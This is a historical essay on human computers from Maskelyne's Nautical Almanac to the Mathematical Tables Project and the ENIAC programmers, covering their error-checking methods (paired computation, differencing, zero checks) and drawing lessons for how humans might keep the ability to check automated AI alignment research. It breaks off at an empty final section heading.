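# Human computers, their displacement, and what it suggests about checking automated AI research

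## Human computers and the question they raise for AI research

A human computer was a person whose job was to do calculations by hand or with a desk calculator. This was the ordinary meaning of "computer" until the middle of the twentieth century. Observatories, almanac offices, insurance companies, railways, census bureaus and, later, weapons and aircraft laboratories employed computers. They needed people to turn formulas and measurements into usable numbers, such as the Moon's position at noon on a certain day, the range of a shell, or the pressure along a wing in a wind tunnel.

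For most of the occupation's history, human computers worked with pen, paper and printed tables. A table of logarithms, for instance, lets a person multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms. Mary Croarken, in the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2007), explains that a single value in the *Nautical Almanac*, the annual British book of astronomical tables for navigators, could take up to twelve look-ups in other tables and fourteen arithmetical operations. Mechanical calculators came into wide use only from the 1870s. By the 1940s, the women who worked as computers at Langley, the US government's aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, had slide rules, magnifying glasses and desk machines such as the Friden, which could multiply and take square roots. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes their routine of reading pressure measurements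 off photographic film, running the calculations and plotting the results for the engineers.

### Planners, computers and checkers

A large calculation usually involved three kinds of workers. A planner with mathematical training chose the method and broke it into steps. Computers worked through the steps. A checker looked for mistakes, often by comparing two people's answers. On the *Nautical Almanac*, the checker's title was "comparer".

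The planner's contribution is easiest to see in the logarithm tables that the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began in 1791. The historian of science Lorraine Daston describes how he divided the work in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. At the top, a few distinguished mathematicians supplied formulas, seven or eight "algebraicists" put these into workable numerical form, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the calculations. Those workers could produce logarithms using the method of differences. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which rise by 2 each time. Someone who has never heard of a square can therefore extend the table by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Over a short stretch, a logarithm is close enough to a polynomial for the same procedure to work with more columns of differences.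 Prony's workers did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day.

The Mathematical Tables Project, which a US relief agency set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, divided the labour further. A planning committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch wrote the worksheets. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, a short history by the US standards agency, most of the computers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in one colour of pencil and negative ones in another, and a sign on the wall told them to pass any sum with both colours to a different group. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a history note from the US signals intelligence agency, adds that a separate group checked the finished work for errors.

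The best-known description of a human computer's job is in Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the digital computer to philosophers as a device that could carry out any operation a human computer could. Turing's human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules are in a book, which changes with each new job. The human computer has as much paper as the job needs and may use a desk machine for the sums, though Turing thought that unimportant.

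This fits the adding groups in New York very well but most earlier offices badly. Turing went on to call the rule book "a convenient fiction", since real computers remember what they have to do. Anyone who wants a machine to imitate them, he said, must ask how they do it and translate the answer into instructions. The historian David Alan Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, found that before 1938 most hand-computing organisations relied on well-educated assistants who could work independently. Each of the *Nautical Almanac*'s first computers did a whole calculation from start to finish. As late as the 1920s, a superintendent of the Almanac could tell one man, W. F. Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy ready for the printer four or five months later. Once calculating machines came into the office, Daston reports, the same job went to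 six or seven people with 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions, and preparing the work for them took up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole. So the worker with no authority to deviate was partly a product of a reorganisation that began well before electronic machines.

The occupation started small. In the 1750s three French astronomers divided the calculation of the return of Halley's Comet among themselves. From the 1760s Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, had four to nine people at a time working on the *Nautical Almanac* from home, 35 in all by 1811. The British government moved that work into a London office in the early 1830s. Staffs were much larger in the twentieth century. The Mathematical Tables Project had about 450 people at its peak, and about 400 women had trained at Langley by 1946. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) counts nearly 200 women who calculated shell trajectories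 for the US Army during the Second World War. In a Mathematical Association of America review of a later book by Grier, Amy Shell-Gellasch writes that electronic computers replaced the large computing offices within two decades of the war's end. Langley still had human computers into the 1970s, but by then the occupation had almost disappeared.

### The worry about AI research

AI research may now be going through something similar. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do any part of this research, from choosing ideas to designing and running experiments to analysing the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the term similarly and stress that automation comes in degrees, from asking a model for hypotheses to handing all of the work to a team of artificial researchers. The process is well under way, with AI already writing three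 quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and tests whether they do. Some of its tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria for success. Much of the work, such as deciding what an experiment implies, is fuzzy, meaning that the criteria are unclear and competent people may disagree about the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable. Developers can measure capability against a benchmark, but they cannot safely test alignment by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such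 as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over.

An evaluator is a person who judges whether a piece of research or an AI system is sound enough to rely on. Bowkis and colleagues outline a later stage of automation in which AI agents propose the research directions and do most of the work, while human researchers evaluate the output and decide where resources go, much as a funding body does with the projects it funds.

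The people who must judge AI-produced research may lose the ability to do so, or may never gain it. Chan and colleagues say that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that lets them spot errors. Some researchers think this has begun. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more and who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. An Anthropic employee told the company that on some days everything breaks and the reason is unclear. These remarks come from only a few insiders, and they mix being unable to follow the work with no longer trying to, which may need different remedies. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output may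 overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

*Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) predicts a generation of scholars who can operate the tools of science but cannot question them, because AI has taken over the early stages of research in which people used to learn. The passage offers no data for this prediction.

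There is also a reasonable case that automation could improve oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that it could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, that AI systems leave far fuller logs than people do, and that AI tools may themselves become good at finding errors. They compare the change to programmers' move to higher-level languages from assembly code, which spells out a processor's individual operations. Most programmers gave up the lower-level work and now write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The comparison depends on reliable translation between the levels and on faults eventually being noticed. Compilers, which do the translating, mostly meet both conditions. Alignment research may not, if Bowkis and colleagues are right that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the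 mistake.

### Jobs, skills and checking

People who draw lessons from the human computers often conflate three questions: whether the computers kept their jobs, whether they kept their skills, and whether anyone could still check the machine. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

In the 1930s, the superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac* office trusted only two of his staff, the Daniels brothers, to proofread tables. He also judged them "too stereotyped in their habits" to adapt to the new calculating machines. The brothers kept their jobs and their skill, and the office could still check its tables, but it depended on two men who did not use the new machines to do so. At the Mathematical Tables Project, by contrast, most of the computers could not have said whether a table was right, yet according to the NSA note, few if any errors turned up in the published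 volumes. A small group of planners and checkers with good procedures was enough to keep the tables accurate.

The Tables Project matters for AI research because it suggests that an organisation can check its work without every worker being skilled, as long as some are and the procedure sends the work to them. This also means that the widespread loss of a skill is not by itself a disaster. Daston observes that mental calculation has nearly vanished as a common practice, even from classrooms, and hardly anyone thinks bank balances are less accurate as a result. A large part of the question is whether evaluators of AI research are in the position of the bank's customers or of the Daniels brothers.

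The second question, about skills, covers two problems. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Failure to acquire a skill occurs when a newcomer never learns it because a machine does the work that used to teach it. This distinction is used in medicine, where *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits it to Berzin and Topol and calls the newcomer's case "never-skilling". *AI In Dental Education* explains that experienced clinicians risk deskilling through prolonged reliance on AI, while trainees risk never learning the foundations. An expert who is out of practice may still recognise that an answer looks wrong, but a person who never did the work lacks that experience and may not know that anything is missing.

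The newcomer's case may have occurred among human computers, because calculation was often a form of training. Edwin Dunkin started at the Greenwich observatory in 1838 as a seventeen-year-old computer, filling in printed forms about the planet Mercury, and later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. According to a 1948 US Department of Labor bulletin cited by Light, young engineers before the war did calculating work as part of their induction after college. Laboratories removed this part of the engineers' training when they gave the work to a separate staff of women, before any electronic machine arrived. Personnel files would not show whether later engineers understood their test data less well.

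### The historical evidence

Most of what historians know about human computers comes from personnel and account books, official letters, memoirs and interviews. These sources are fairly reliable about who had a job and for how long, but even about that they can mislead. Maskelyne's accounts name John Edwards as a computer until his death in 1784 and his widow Mary after that, but Mary had been doing the calculations all along. In *When Computers Were Human*, Grier describes reconstructing his grandmother's mathematical education from a university transcript because nobody in the family knew of it.

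Memoirs are also biased, since the people who write them tend to be those who did well. Dunkin wrote one, as did Simon Newcomb, who went from computing for the American almanac to fame as an astronomer, and Donald Sadler, who ran the British almanac office from 1936 to 1970 and whose recollections appeared as *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (2008). A computer who left the job in 1950 and never calculated again was much less likely to write one. The interviews are weaker evidence because they took place long after the events. In 1994, Light spoke to Herman Goldstine, who had directed the training of the Army's computers, about events of fifty years before.

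Measurements of skill are almost entirely missing. A 1942 report at Langley claimed that computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day, but the office was praising its own arrangements. There were a few real tests. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet set a calculating prodigy against four department-store cashiers, and the best cashier won at multiplying small numbers. In 1931 two other psychologists tested operators of calculating machines on the French railways and concluded that nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without rest. As Daston describes them, neither study followed the same people before and after a machine took over their work, which is the comparison needed to support a claim of deskilling.

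## How computing offices caught errors, 1765 to 1948

Nevil Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and published the first *Nautical Almanac* two years later. Its most important tables predicted lunar distances, the angles between the Moon and certain fixed stars, for every three hours of the year by Greenwich time. A navigator anywhere in the world could measure one of these angles, look up the Greenwich time at which the almanac predicted it, and compare that with the ship's local time. Each hour of difference meant 15 degrees of longitude. Navigators could predict the angles themselves, but this took over four hours, compared with about thirty minutes using the almanac.

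A wrong digit in these tables could be fatal. Croarken told the Computer Conservation Society that in the worst case it would put a navigator's calculated position off by 60 miles. A mistake of just over two minutes of arc in a predicted angle, a fourteenth of the Moon's apparent width, is enough to do this. The Moon moves against the stars by only a little over half a degree an hour, so the resulting error in longitude is about 27 times as large, or about one degree, which is 60 nautical miles at the equator.

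### Maskelyne's system

Maskelyne managed his computers by post. Each new computer received a set of books and tables, along with an algorithm for every calculation, which Maskelyne called a "computing rule". He insisted that everyone follow these rules and wrote to each computer when he changed a rule. He also kept track of the books. When a computer named Philip Turner died in March 1800 owing rent, Maskelyne had to pay £10 to get Turner's books back from a pawnshop.

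Two computers took each month of the almanac. (Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades* describes a pair for each half of the year, which may only mean that the same pair often did several months.) For the Moon, the work went like this:

1. One computer calculated the Moon's longitude and latitude for noon on each day. The other, the "anti-computer", calculated them for each midnight.
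2. Both sent their handwritten tables to Maskelyne in Greenwich, who forwarded them to the comparer.
3. The comparer merged the two tables, which gave him a position for every twelve hours. He then checked the positions by differencing: he subtracted neighbouring entries, then subtracted neighbouring results, and so on, six times over.
4. Once he was sure of the positions, he sent them back. The computers interpolated between them to find the Moon's place every three hours, and then calculated the lunar distances.
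5. The comparer compared the two computers' results and wrote to them with corrections wherever they disagreed. He also calculated some typical values himself, as a check against systematic errors.
6. Once a year, Maskelyne compared the almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published a list of corrections if he needed to.

The comparer checked the Moon's positions before anyone used them in further calculations, because a wrong position would have caused errors in the lunar distances on either side of it. The computers also took differences of their own tables before posting them. Some finished a month's tables in three or four weeks and others took three or four months, so Maskelyne and his comparers usually had several months of the almanac in progress at once.

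### Copying and shared error

In 1770 a comparer, Malachy Hitchens, noticed that the tables he had received from Joseph Keach (some histories spell it Keech) and Reuben Robbins were too similar. They had been copying from each other. Both lived in London, moved in the same circle and went to the same coffee house. Maskelyne dismissed them and demanded that they pay for the extra work they had caused Hitchens. From then on he tried to assign each month's tables to two people who lived far apart.

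A comparer could reasonably worry about too much agreement between two computers. If two honest computers each get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, they should disagree on about five of the 240 three-hourly entries in a thirty-day month. The chance that they disagree on none is less than 1 per cent.

Copying would have made Maskelyne's check much less effective. The check relied on independent computation, in which two people do the same calculation without sharing any work and someone then compares the answers. Under the same assumption that each computer gets 1 entry in 100 wrong, the chance that both are wrong on a given entry is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the second computer copies from the first, both are wrong whenever the first is, which is 1 time in 100.

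The middle row of this table shows an intermediate case, which assumes that a tenth of each computer's mistakes are shared errors. A shared error is a mistake that two computers both make because of a common source, such as a misprint in a logarithm table they both use. The figures are the number of entries, out of 10,000, that every computer gets wrong.

| How the computers work | Two computers | Three computers |
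|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.01 |
| With a tenth of mistakes shared | 11 | 10 |
| By copying | 100 | 100 |

Adding a third person helps a great deal if everyone works independently, but hardly at all if they share even a small part of their mistakes. The real gap is wider than these numbers indicate, because a comparer misses an entry only when everyone has the same wrong answer. Copied mistakes always match, but people who make mistakes independently usually write down different wrong numbers, which the comparer notices.

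Maskelyne made it hard for his computers to collude by choosing people who lived far apart. But they still worked from the same rules, and probably from many of the same books. If a rule was wrong, a computer in Cornwall and another in Norwich would both get the wrong answer.

The yearly comparison with the French almanac could in principle catch mistakes of this kind, because a different office had produced it. According to Croarken, the French list of corrections was usually longer. This is only weak evidence that the British tables were better, since a long list can also mean that somebody looked harder. It is also unclear how independent the two almanacs were. In 1774 a critic accused the British of copying the French, but Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) thinks it more likely that the French copied the British. Maskelyne could learn nothing from agreement on any figures that one office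 had copied from the other.

### Differencing

Croarken remarks that repeating a calculation and comparing results is not the best way to find errors. Differencing is often better, and one person can do it alone. The checker reverses Prony's method of building a table, starting with the finished table and working back to the differences.

Here is a table of x³ in which one entry is wrong. The cube of 5 is 125, but the computer has written 126. (First and third differences belong between two rows, and appear here on the upper one.)

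| x | Entry | First difference | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 12 | 6 | |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 62 | 25 | 3 | −4 |
| 5 | **126** | 90 | 28 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | 37 | 5 | −4 |
| 7 | 343 | 169 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 512 | 217 | 48 | | |
| 9 | 729 | | | | |

In a correct table of cubes the third differences are all 6, so the fourth differences are all zero. The mistake turns them into 1, −4, 6, −4, 1. These are the coefficients in the expansion of (a − b)⁴, and they appear whatever the function is. If the entry had been too large by 3, the pattern would have been 3, −12, 18, −12, 3. The checker can therefore find the wrong entry, which is beside the largest number, and tell how much too large or too small it is.

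Most tabulated functions are not cubics, but their higher differences, like those of Prony's logarithms, are small and change smoothly over a short stretch, so an isolated mistake stands out. Rounding can hide small mistakes, however, because each printed entry may be off by up to half a unit in its last digit. In the worst case, the rounding errors in five neighbouring entries add up to eight units in a fourth difference. A mistake of one unit contributes at most six, so it can go unnoticed.

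Differencing also let Maskelyne give the noons to one computer and the midnights to another, so that neither repeated the other's work. Suppose the midnight computer misread a rule and made every longitude too large by the same amount. His table would still look smooth, but in the merged table every second entry would be too large. This would produce a zigzag in the differences that doubled with each round of subtraction after the first. By the sixth differences it would be 32 times the original mistake, which a comparer would easily notice. If both computers had misread the rule in the same way, the merged table would be smooth and differencing would not reveal the mistake.

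The main weakness of differencing is that it tests whether entries fit with their neighbours, and entries from a wrong formula usually fit together very well. If a planner wanted x³ but wrote instructions for x³ + x, the computers would produce 2, 10, 30, 68, 130 and so on. Every entry would be wrong, but every fourth difference would still be zero, and a second computer following the same instructions would get the same numbers.

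A comparer who calculated a few values himself could catch a rule that both computers had misread, but not a bad rule that he relied on too. Checking arithmetic also could not have shown anyone in Maskelyne's network an error in the astronomical theory behind the rules, because finding one would have required observing the Moon.

### Zero checks and punched cards

Checkers can also use regularities other than smoothness. Grier's *When Computers Were Human* describes how Mary Clem, a human computer at Iowa State College's statistical laboratory in the 1930s, used what she called a "zero check". This is a sum that must come to zero if all the figures in it are right.

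Statistical work offers many such sums. The numbers 4, 7, 10 and 15 have an average of 9. Their deviations from it are −5, −2, 1 and 6, which add up to zero. A computer who had miscalculated the average as 8 would get a total of 4 and know to look again. The check takes a few seconds and needs no second person, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the data. Someone who copies the 15 as 19 but makes no other mistake gets an average of 10, and the deviations still add up to zero.

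Leslie John Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer, joined the Nautical Almanac Office in the mid-1920s and ran it from 1930 to 1936. He tried to eliminate some sources of error. Columbia University's biographical page *L.J. Comrie* credits him with the first scientific use of punched-card machines, which their makers had designed for business.

Comrie's first large job was the position of the Moon from 1935 to 2000. Astronomers treat the Moon's motion as a sum of many regular cycles of different lengths, so they find its position on a given date by looking up the value of each cycle and adding them together. Comrie's staff took these values from tables by the astronomer E. W. Brown and punched them onto half a million cards, with about forty holes in each. A sorter grouped the cards by date. A tabulating machine then added each group, printed the total, cleared its counters and started on the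 next group without an operator's help. The machine processed roughly 100 million figures in seven months. Brown had done a great deal of this work by hand, and Comrie remembered his "ecstasies of rapture" on seeing the machine add 20 or 30 figures a second. Comrie's articles differ on whether this happened in 1928 or 1929.

Comrie estimated that the job would cost £6000 by hand, a figure he thought was probably too low, and under £1500 with the machines. Hiring the sorter and tabulator cost about £2 a day, or at most about £430 over seven months, so most of the money must have gone on other things, presumably the cards, the punching and the staff. In April 1928 he had still thought the equipment too expensive to be practical in most cases.

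The machine took over the additions and the copying of totals, both of which people often get wrong. People still chose what to punch and punched the cards. A single card could enter up to twenty totals over the 65 years, so one wrong hole could spoil twenty entries. Because a card was never grouped with the same cards twice, these entries would usually have been far apart, and a checker could have found them by differencing. Differencing would not have caught a mistake in Brown's theory, because its effect would have varied smoothly through the whole table.

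### The Mathematical Tables Project

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York took almost the opposite approach to Comrie's. Its purpose was to give people work, so most of the staff used pencil and paper, although desk calculators were fairly common by then, according to the NSA note. According to NIST, the project had only a few adding machines, all second-hand. The leaders used these to calculate starting values and verify results.

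Gertrude Blanch, who planned the work, had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent fourteen years in office jobs, eventually managing a hat-maker's office. The methods she needed were scattered across journals in astronomy, physics and electrical engineering, so she sent assistants to libraries around New York to find them. She and her fellow mathematicians then turned each method into the project's one-operation worksheets. Rankin explains in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that the worksheets also let the computers check their own work and each other's. Floor supervisors then checked the work again, and Blanch did the final check.

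Blanch soon found that calculating every number two or three times was not enough. Grier writes in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America, that she learned what applied mathematicians had long known, that people who do the same calculation by the same technique tend to make the same mistakes. Repeating the calculations would therefore leave many errors in place, so she had the computers take differences as well.

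The project's 1939 tables of the exponential function show how many layers of checking it used. This function, e^x, where e is about 2.718, appears in almost any calculation about growth or decay. The volume contains some 53,000 values, most of them to 15 or 18 decimal places. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's tables of the exponential function* (Roegel, 2017) describes how the project produced and tested them.

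It began with 72 key values, which it calculated directly from the series

e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

Van Orstrand had already published these values to more than sixty decimal places, but the project calculated them again. It then filled in the values between them by multiplying repeatedly by e^0.01, which gives e^0.02, e^0.03 and so on. At intervals this produced a value the project had already calculated from the series, and a mistake anywhere along the way would have made the two disagree. This is a better check than having two people do the same multiplication, because two different methods are less likely to produce the same error. The staff also worked to 25 decimal places for a part of the table that would be printed to 18, which kept rounding errors well away from the printed digits.

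Next came what the project called the Curvature Test. For an entry e^x and its neighbours at a distance h on either side,

e^(x+h) + e^(x−h) − 2e^x = e^x (h² + h⁴/12 + …)

In most of the table h was 0.0001. For every second entry, the staff worked out the left-hand side from the table, subtracted the first two terms on the right, and checked that the remainder was smaller than 10⁻²⁶. Each entry in between was next to two of these, so it was tested twice.

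Plain differencing works for any smooth function, but this test works only for exponentials, so even a correct table of cubes would fail it. The test would also miss an error that made every entry too large by the same percentage, because both sides of the equation would grow together. The key values from the series guarded against that error.

In the Geometric Test, the staff added up the entries in the final manuscript in groups of ten and compared the sums with totals calculated in advance. Each entry is the one before it multiplied by e^h, so the planners could work out the correct total from the first entry alone. When h is 0.0001, the total is about 10.0045 times the first entry. The test was good at finding copying mistakes, but it would have missed a typist's swap of two neighbouring entries within a group, because the sum would have stayed the same.

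The last test would have caught a swap because it gave neighbouring entries different weights. The staff multiplied five consecutive entries by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 respectively, then added the results. The total had to be almost exactly h⁴ times the first entry. These are the same weights as in the table of cubes, but the staff did not have to write out the columns of differences. Each group of five began with the last entry of the previous group, so one sum covered four new entries.

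Roegel reconstructed the whole volume, compared a number of values with the original, and found no errors. An error rate of one entry in a hundred would have left about 530 wrong entries. His comparison, though partial, is better evidence of accuracy than the almanac's reputation. As a relief project, it also had an unusual amount of labour available for checking, and few other computing offices could have gone over a table so many times.

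Sources disagree on how many volumes the project published. The NSA note gives 28, which matches the total for the main tables that Roegel lists for 1939 to 1949. NIST's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a short history of a later reference book, gives 37, but that figure probably includes pamphlets. In *Mathematical Tables* (1947), a catalogue from the National Bureau of Standards, which had taken over the project, items MT18 to MT35 are reprints of journal articles, some only two pages long. So 28 is the better count of books. The NSA note is wrong that Columbia University Press published all of them, since the catalogue lists Columbia's volumes separately from those on sale at the Government Printing Office.

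### Who could find a mistake

Maskelyne's computers were mostly schoolmasters, clergymen, surveyors and astronomers between voyages. Each did whole calculations and knew how to take differences, so a computer who got an absurd position for the Moon had a fair chance of noticing and finding the wrong step. Some clearly understood what the tables were for. Joshua Moore, who computed full-time from an inn in Cambridge, emigrated to America in 1793 and later wrote to Thomas Jefferson with advice on finding longitude while mapping the interior of the continent.

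Even so, the network seems to have depended heavily on Maskelyne. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work appears to have suffered after he died in 1811, and that an Act of 1818 put the almanac under new management. Skilled computers still needed someone to write the rules, choose the pairs and make sure their results were compared.

The Tables Project had only about 12 mathematicians, and it divided the skills needed for checking between planners and staff in an unusual way. A planner had to understand the exponential series to devise the Curvature Test, but the staff needed only arithmetic to carry it out, and the planners could divide that arithmetic up like any other calculation. A computer could therefore discover that a table was wrong without knowing what the table represented. She could report that a sum had not come out right,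 and someone else had to find out why.

Much of that work fell to very few people. Ida Rhodes helped Blanch with the mathematics and the checking. She was also a trained nurse, and she spent most of her days looking after computers with tuberculosis, epilepsy and other conditions. She and Blanch started their own work in the evening, after everyone else had gone home.

The war made the computers more dependent on the planners. For secret calculations, Blanch removed the units, the physical description of the problem and anything else that might reveal its purpose, so the computers could not notice when an answer was physically impossible.

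Some computers learned more than their worksheets required. The project held lunchtime seminars, and Grier writes that many of the people who later wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* learned their skills there and on the computing floor. But if Blanch had put the wrong function on a worksheet, most of the staff would not have discovered it by checking each other's additions, and it would have taken another mathematician to notice.

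## From computing to programming on ENIAC, 1942 to 1955

The human computers who worked for the US Army in Philadelphia during the Second World War usually knew that their numbers described the path of a shell or a bomb. They worked for the Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It produced firing tables, the booklets gun crews used to find the right angle for a given distance. According to a US Army history, the laboratory had a handful of trained civilian computers just before the war. In 1942 it sent six people to start a unit at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, and the unit grew to eight sections with about 80 women and three men.

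*The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996) contains recollections by ten of the women, most written about fifty years after the war. Fritz had joined the laboratory as a programmer in 1948. The Army first hired women with mathematics degrees, then other graduates, then high school leavers who were good at mathematics, and gave the later recruits classes. Marlyn Wescoff, who had studied English and social studies, remembered about three months of all-day classes that included calculus. Even Kathleen McNulty, a mathematics graduate, had never heard of numerical integration, the method the job depended on. She learned little from the textbook chapters and began to understand only when someone showed her the steps on a calculating sheet.

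### A trajectory by hand

Numerical integration calculates a path in small steps of time. Suppose a gun fires a shell straight up at 100 feet per second with no air resistance. Gravity reduces the velocity by 32 feet per second every second. To get the height after each second, the computer averages the velocities at the start and end of that second and adds the result to the previous height.

| Seconds | Velocity | Height |
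|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 68 | 84 |
| 2 | 36 | 136 |
| 3 | 4 | 156 |
| 4 | −28 | 144 |

A real shell's trajectory takes much more work to compute because air resistance changes with the shell's speed and the state of the air. McNulty, whom Light quotes, recalled about fifteen multiplications and a square root for every tenth of a second of flight. Near the speed of sound, where a shell wobbles, the computers might use steps of a hundredth of a second. They checked their work every four lines with Simpson's rule, which gives the total distance from evenly spaced velocities. In the example above, it gives (100 + 4×68 + 2×36 + 4×4 − 28)/3 = 144, which matches the last height. At one point about 100 women worked in two shifts, and each shift continued the trajectories the previous one had left unfinished.

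According to the U.S. Army's short history of ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory. The differential analyzer, a mechanical device for solving differential equations, took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* also gives 30 seconds for ENIAC, but only 12 hours by hand. Among historians, Light gives a range of twenty minutes to several days for the older methods, and Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley, in Communications of the ACM's *Innovators Assemble* (2015), write that ENIAC was "thousands of times faster" than the women with desk calculators. ENIAC was 2,400 times faster by the Army's figures and 1,440 times faster by the university's.

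McNulty's description allows a rough check. A 60-second flight in steps of a tenth of a second has 600 steps. At fifteen multiplications a step, that is about 9,000 multiplications. *Working on ENIAC* (Haigh and Priestley, 2016) puts the machine's speed at roughly 300 multiplications a second, so it would have needed about 30 seconds for the multiplications. A person taking 20 hours would spend two minutes on each step, which seems fast for fifteen multiplications and a square root. Either the human computers used longer steps where the path was smooth, or 20 hours is too low.

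These times exclude setting up the machine, which took many hours of plugging in cables and setting switches. With set-up included, ENIAC would have saved much less time on a single trajectory. But a firing table needed many trajectories, and one set-up could serve for all of them.

ENIAC was also too late for the war. *ENIAC Errors in Isaacson's The Innovators*, a page on the website for Haigh, Priestley and Crispin Rope's history *ENIAC in Action*, dates ENIAC's first production work on trajectories to August 1946.

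### Choosing and training the six

In 1945 the Army chose six of its Philadelphia computers to work on ENIAC: McNulty, Wescoff, Frances Bilas, Ruth Lichterman, Betty Snyder and Betty Jean Jennings, who later went by her married name, Jean Bartik. Four had degrees in mathematics, and Snyder had one in journalism.

People who were there disagree about how the Army chose them. Herman Goldstine, the Army's representative at the Moore School, told Light that he had assigned "six of the best computers". Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight sections, remembered that he or his colleagues had asked each supervisor to name someone she could spare from urgent work. Supervisors could not apply. Bartik remembered an open meeting followed by interviews, in which Goldstine asked whether she was afraid of electricity. She was the second reserve, and got the job because one woman did not want to give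 up a nice apartment and the first reserve did not want to cut short a holiday.

These accounts are compatible if the supervisors' suggestions came before the interviews. But Goldstine's "best" is probably too strong, because Bartik had started work that spring and thought she was well behind everyone else.

In June 1945 five of the six went to Aberdeen to learn to use IBM punched-card machines, which ENIAC needed for all its input and output. Bilas joined the group later. They learned to wire the control boards of a tabulator, a sorter and other machines. They also took apart a board the laboratory had designed for fourth-order differences, so the laboratory had already converted at least one of the table-makers' methods from paper to wiring.

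They had no manual for ENIAC itself, because Adele Goldstine, a mathematician married to Herman, did not finish it until June 1946. McNulty said somebody handed them a stack of wiring diagrams and told them to figure out how the machine worked and then how to program it. They studied the diagrams in pairs wherever they could find a desk, and asked the engineers questions. Arthur Burks, who had helped design the machine, explained the accumulators, which stored numbers and added to them. Once McNulty understood an accumulator, she could trace most of the other circuits herself.

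ENIAC had forty panels, including twenty accumulators. Cables carried pulses between units, and switches determined what a unit did when a pulse arrived. In an addition, for example, a pulse made one accumulator send its number and another receive it. A further pulse then started the next operation. A unit called the master programmer could make the machine repeat a sequence of operations. Fritz compared preparing a new problem to designing a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts.

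### Old skills and new ones

Breaking an integration into steps was the skill that carried over most directly. Each line of a trajectory sheet became one pass through a repeated sequence on the machine, with accumulators in place of columns. But ENIAC could do several operations at once, so the women also had to keep track of when each unit would finish. They spent a lot of time inventing a notation for this.

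The programmers also had to specify steps that a human computer would take without being told. The night before ENIAC's public demonstration in February 1946, Bartik and Snyder had a trajectory program that ran perfectly except that it did not stop when the shell hit the ground. A human computer would have stopped on seeing the height go below zero. Bartik and Snyder checked everything until about two in the morning. Snyder worked out the answer overnight, then came in and changed one switch on the master programmer.

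Experience with trajectories probably also helped the women recognise impossible numbers, although there is less direct evidence for this. Homé McAllister, who calculated firing tables by hand at Aberdeen before she programmed ENIAC, described how a program for tracking a V-2 missile suddenly became erratic. She and her colleagues looked for the point where it went wrong and found that the missile had flown much higher than anyone had told them it would. The machine and the arithmetic were sound, but the program could not handle numbers that large, so they added new branches to it and carried on.

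The women's experience with calculating varied. Bartik had done it for about three months. McNulty and Bilas had spent most of the war running the differential analyzer, which probably taught them more about setting up and monitoring a machine than about arithmetic.

Tracing a fault took knowledge of both the machine and the problem it was solving, because a wrong answer could come from the mathematics, the set-up, a loose cable or any one of nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes. The cleaners sometimes knocked out a cable with a mop and plugged it back in wherever there was an opening. Bartik thought that the six could diagnose problems "as well as, if not better than, the engineer", because they knew both. She was praising her own group, but McAllister, who came later, also remembered telling technicians which tube to replace.

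This skill was in high demand. Haigh and Priestley found that in December 1947 the laboratory spent 49 per cent of ENIAC's time on checking, diagnosing and repairing the hardware and 17 per cent on setting up and testing problems. The machine did productive work for two hours a week. One mathematician used three weeks of machine time before getting anything useful, because of problems including intermittent faults, unreliable power supplies and a mistake in the mathematics.

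### The test trajectory

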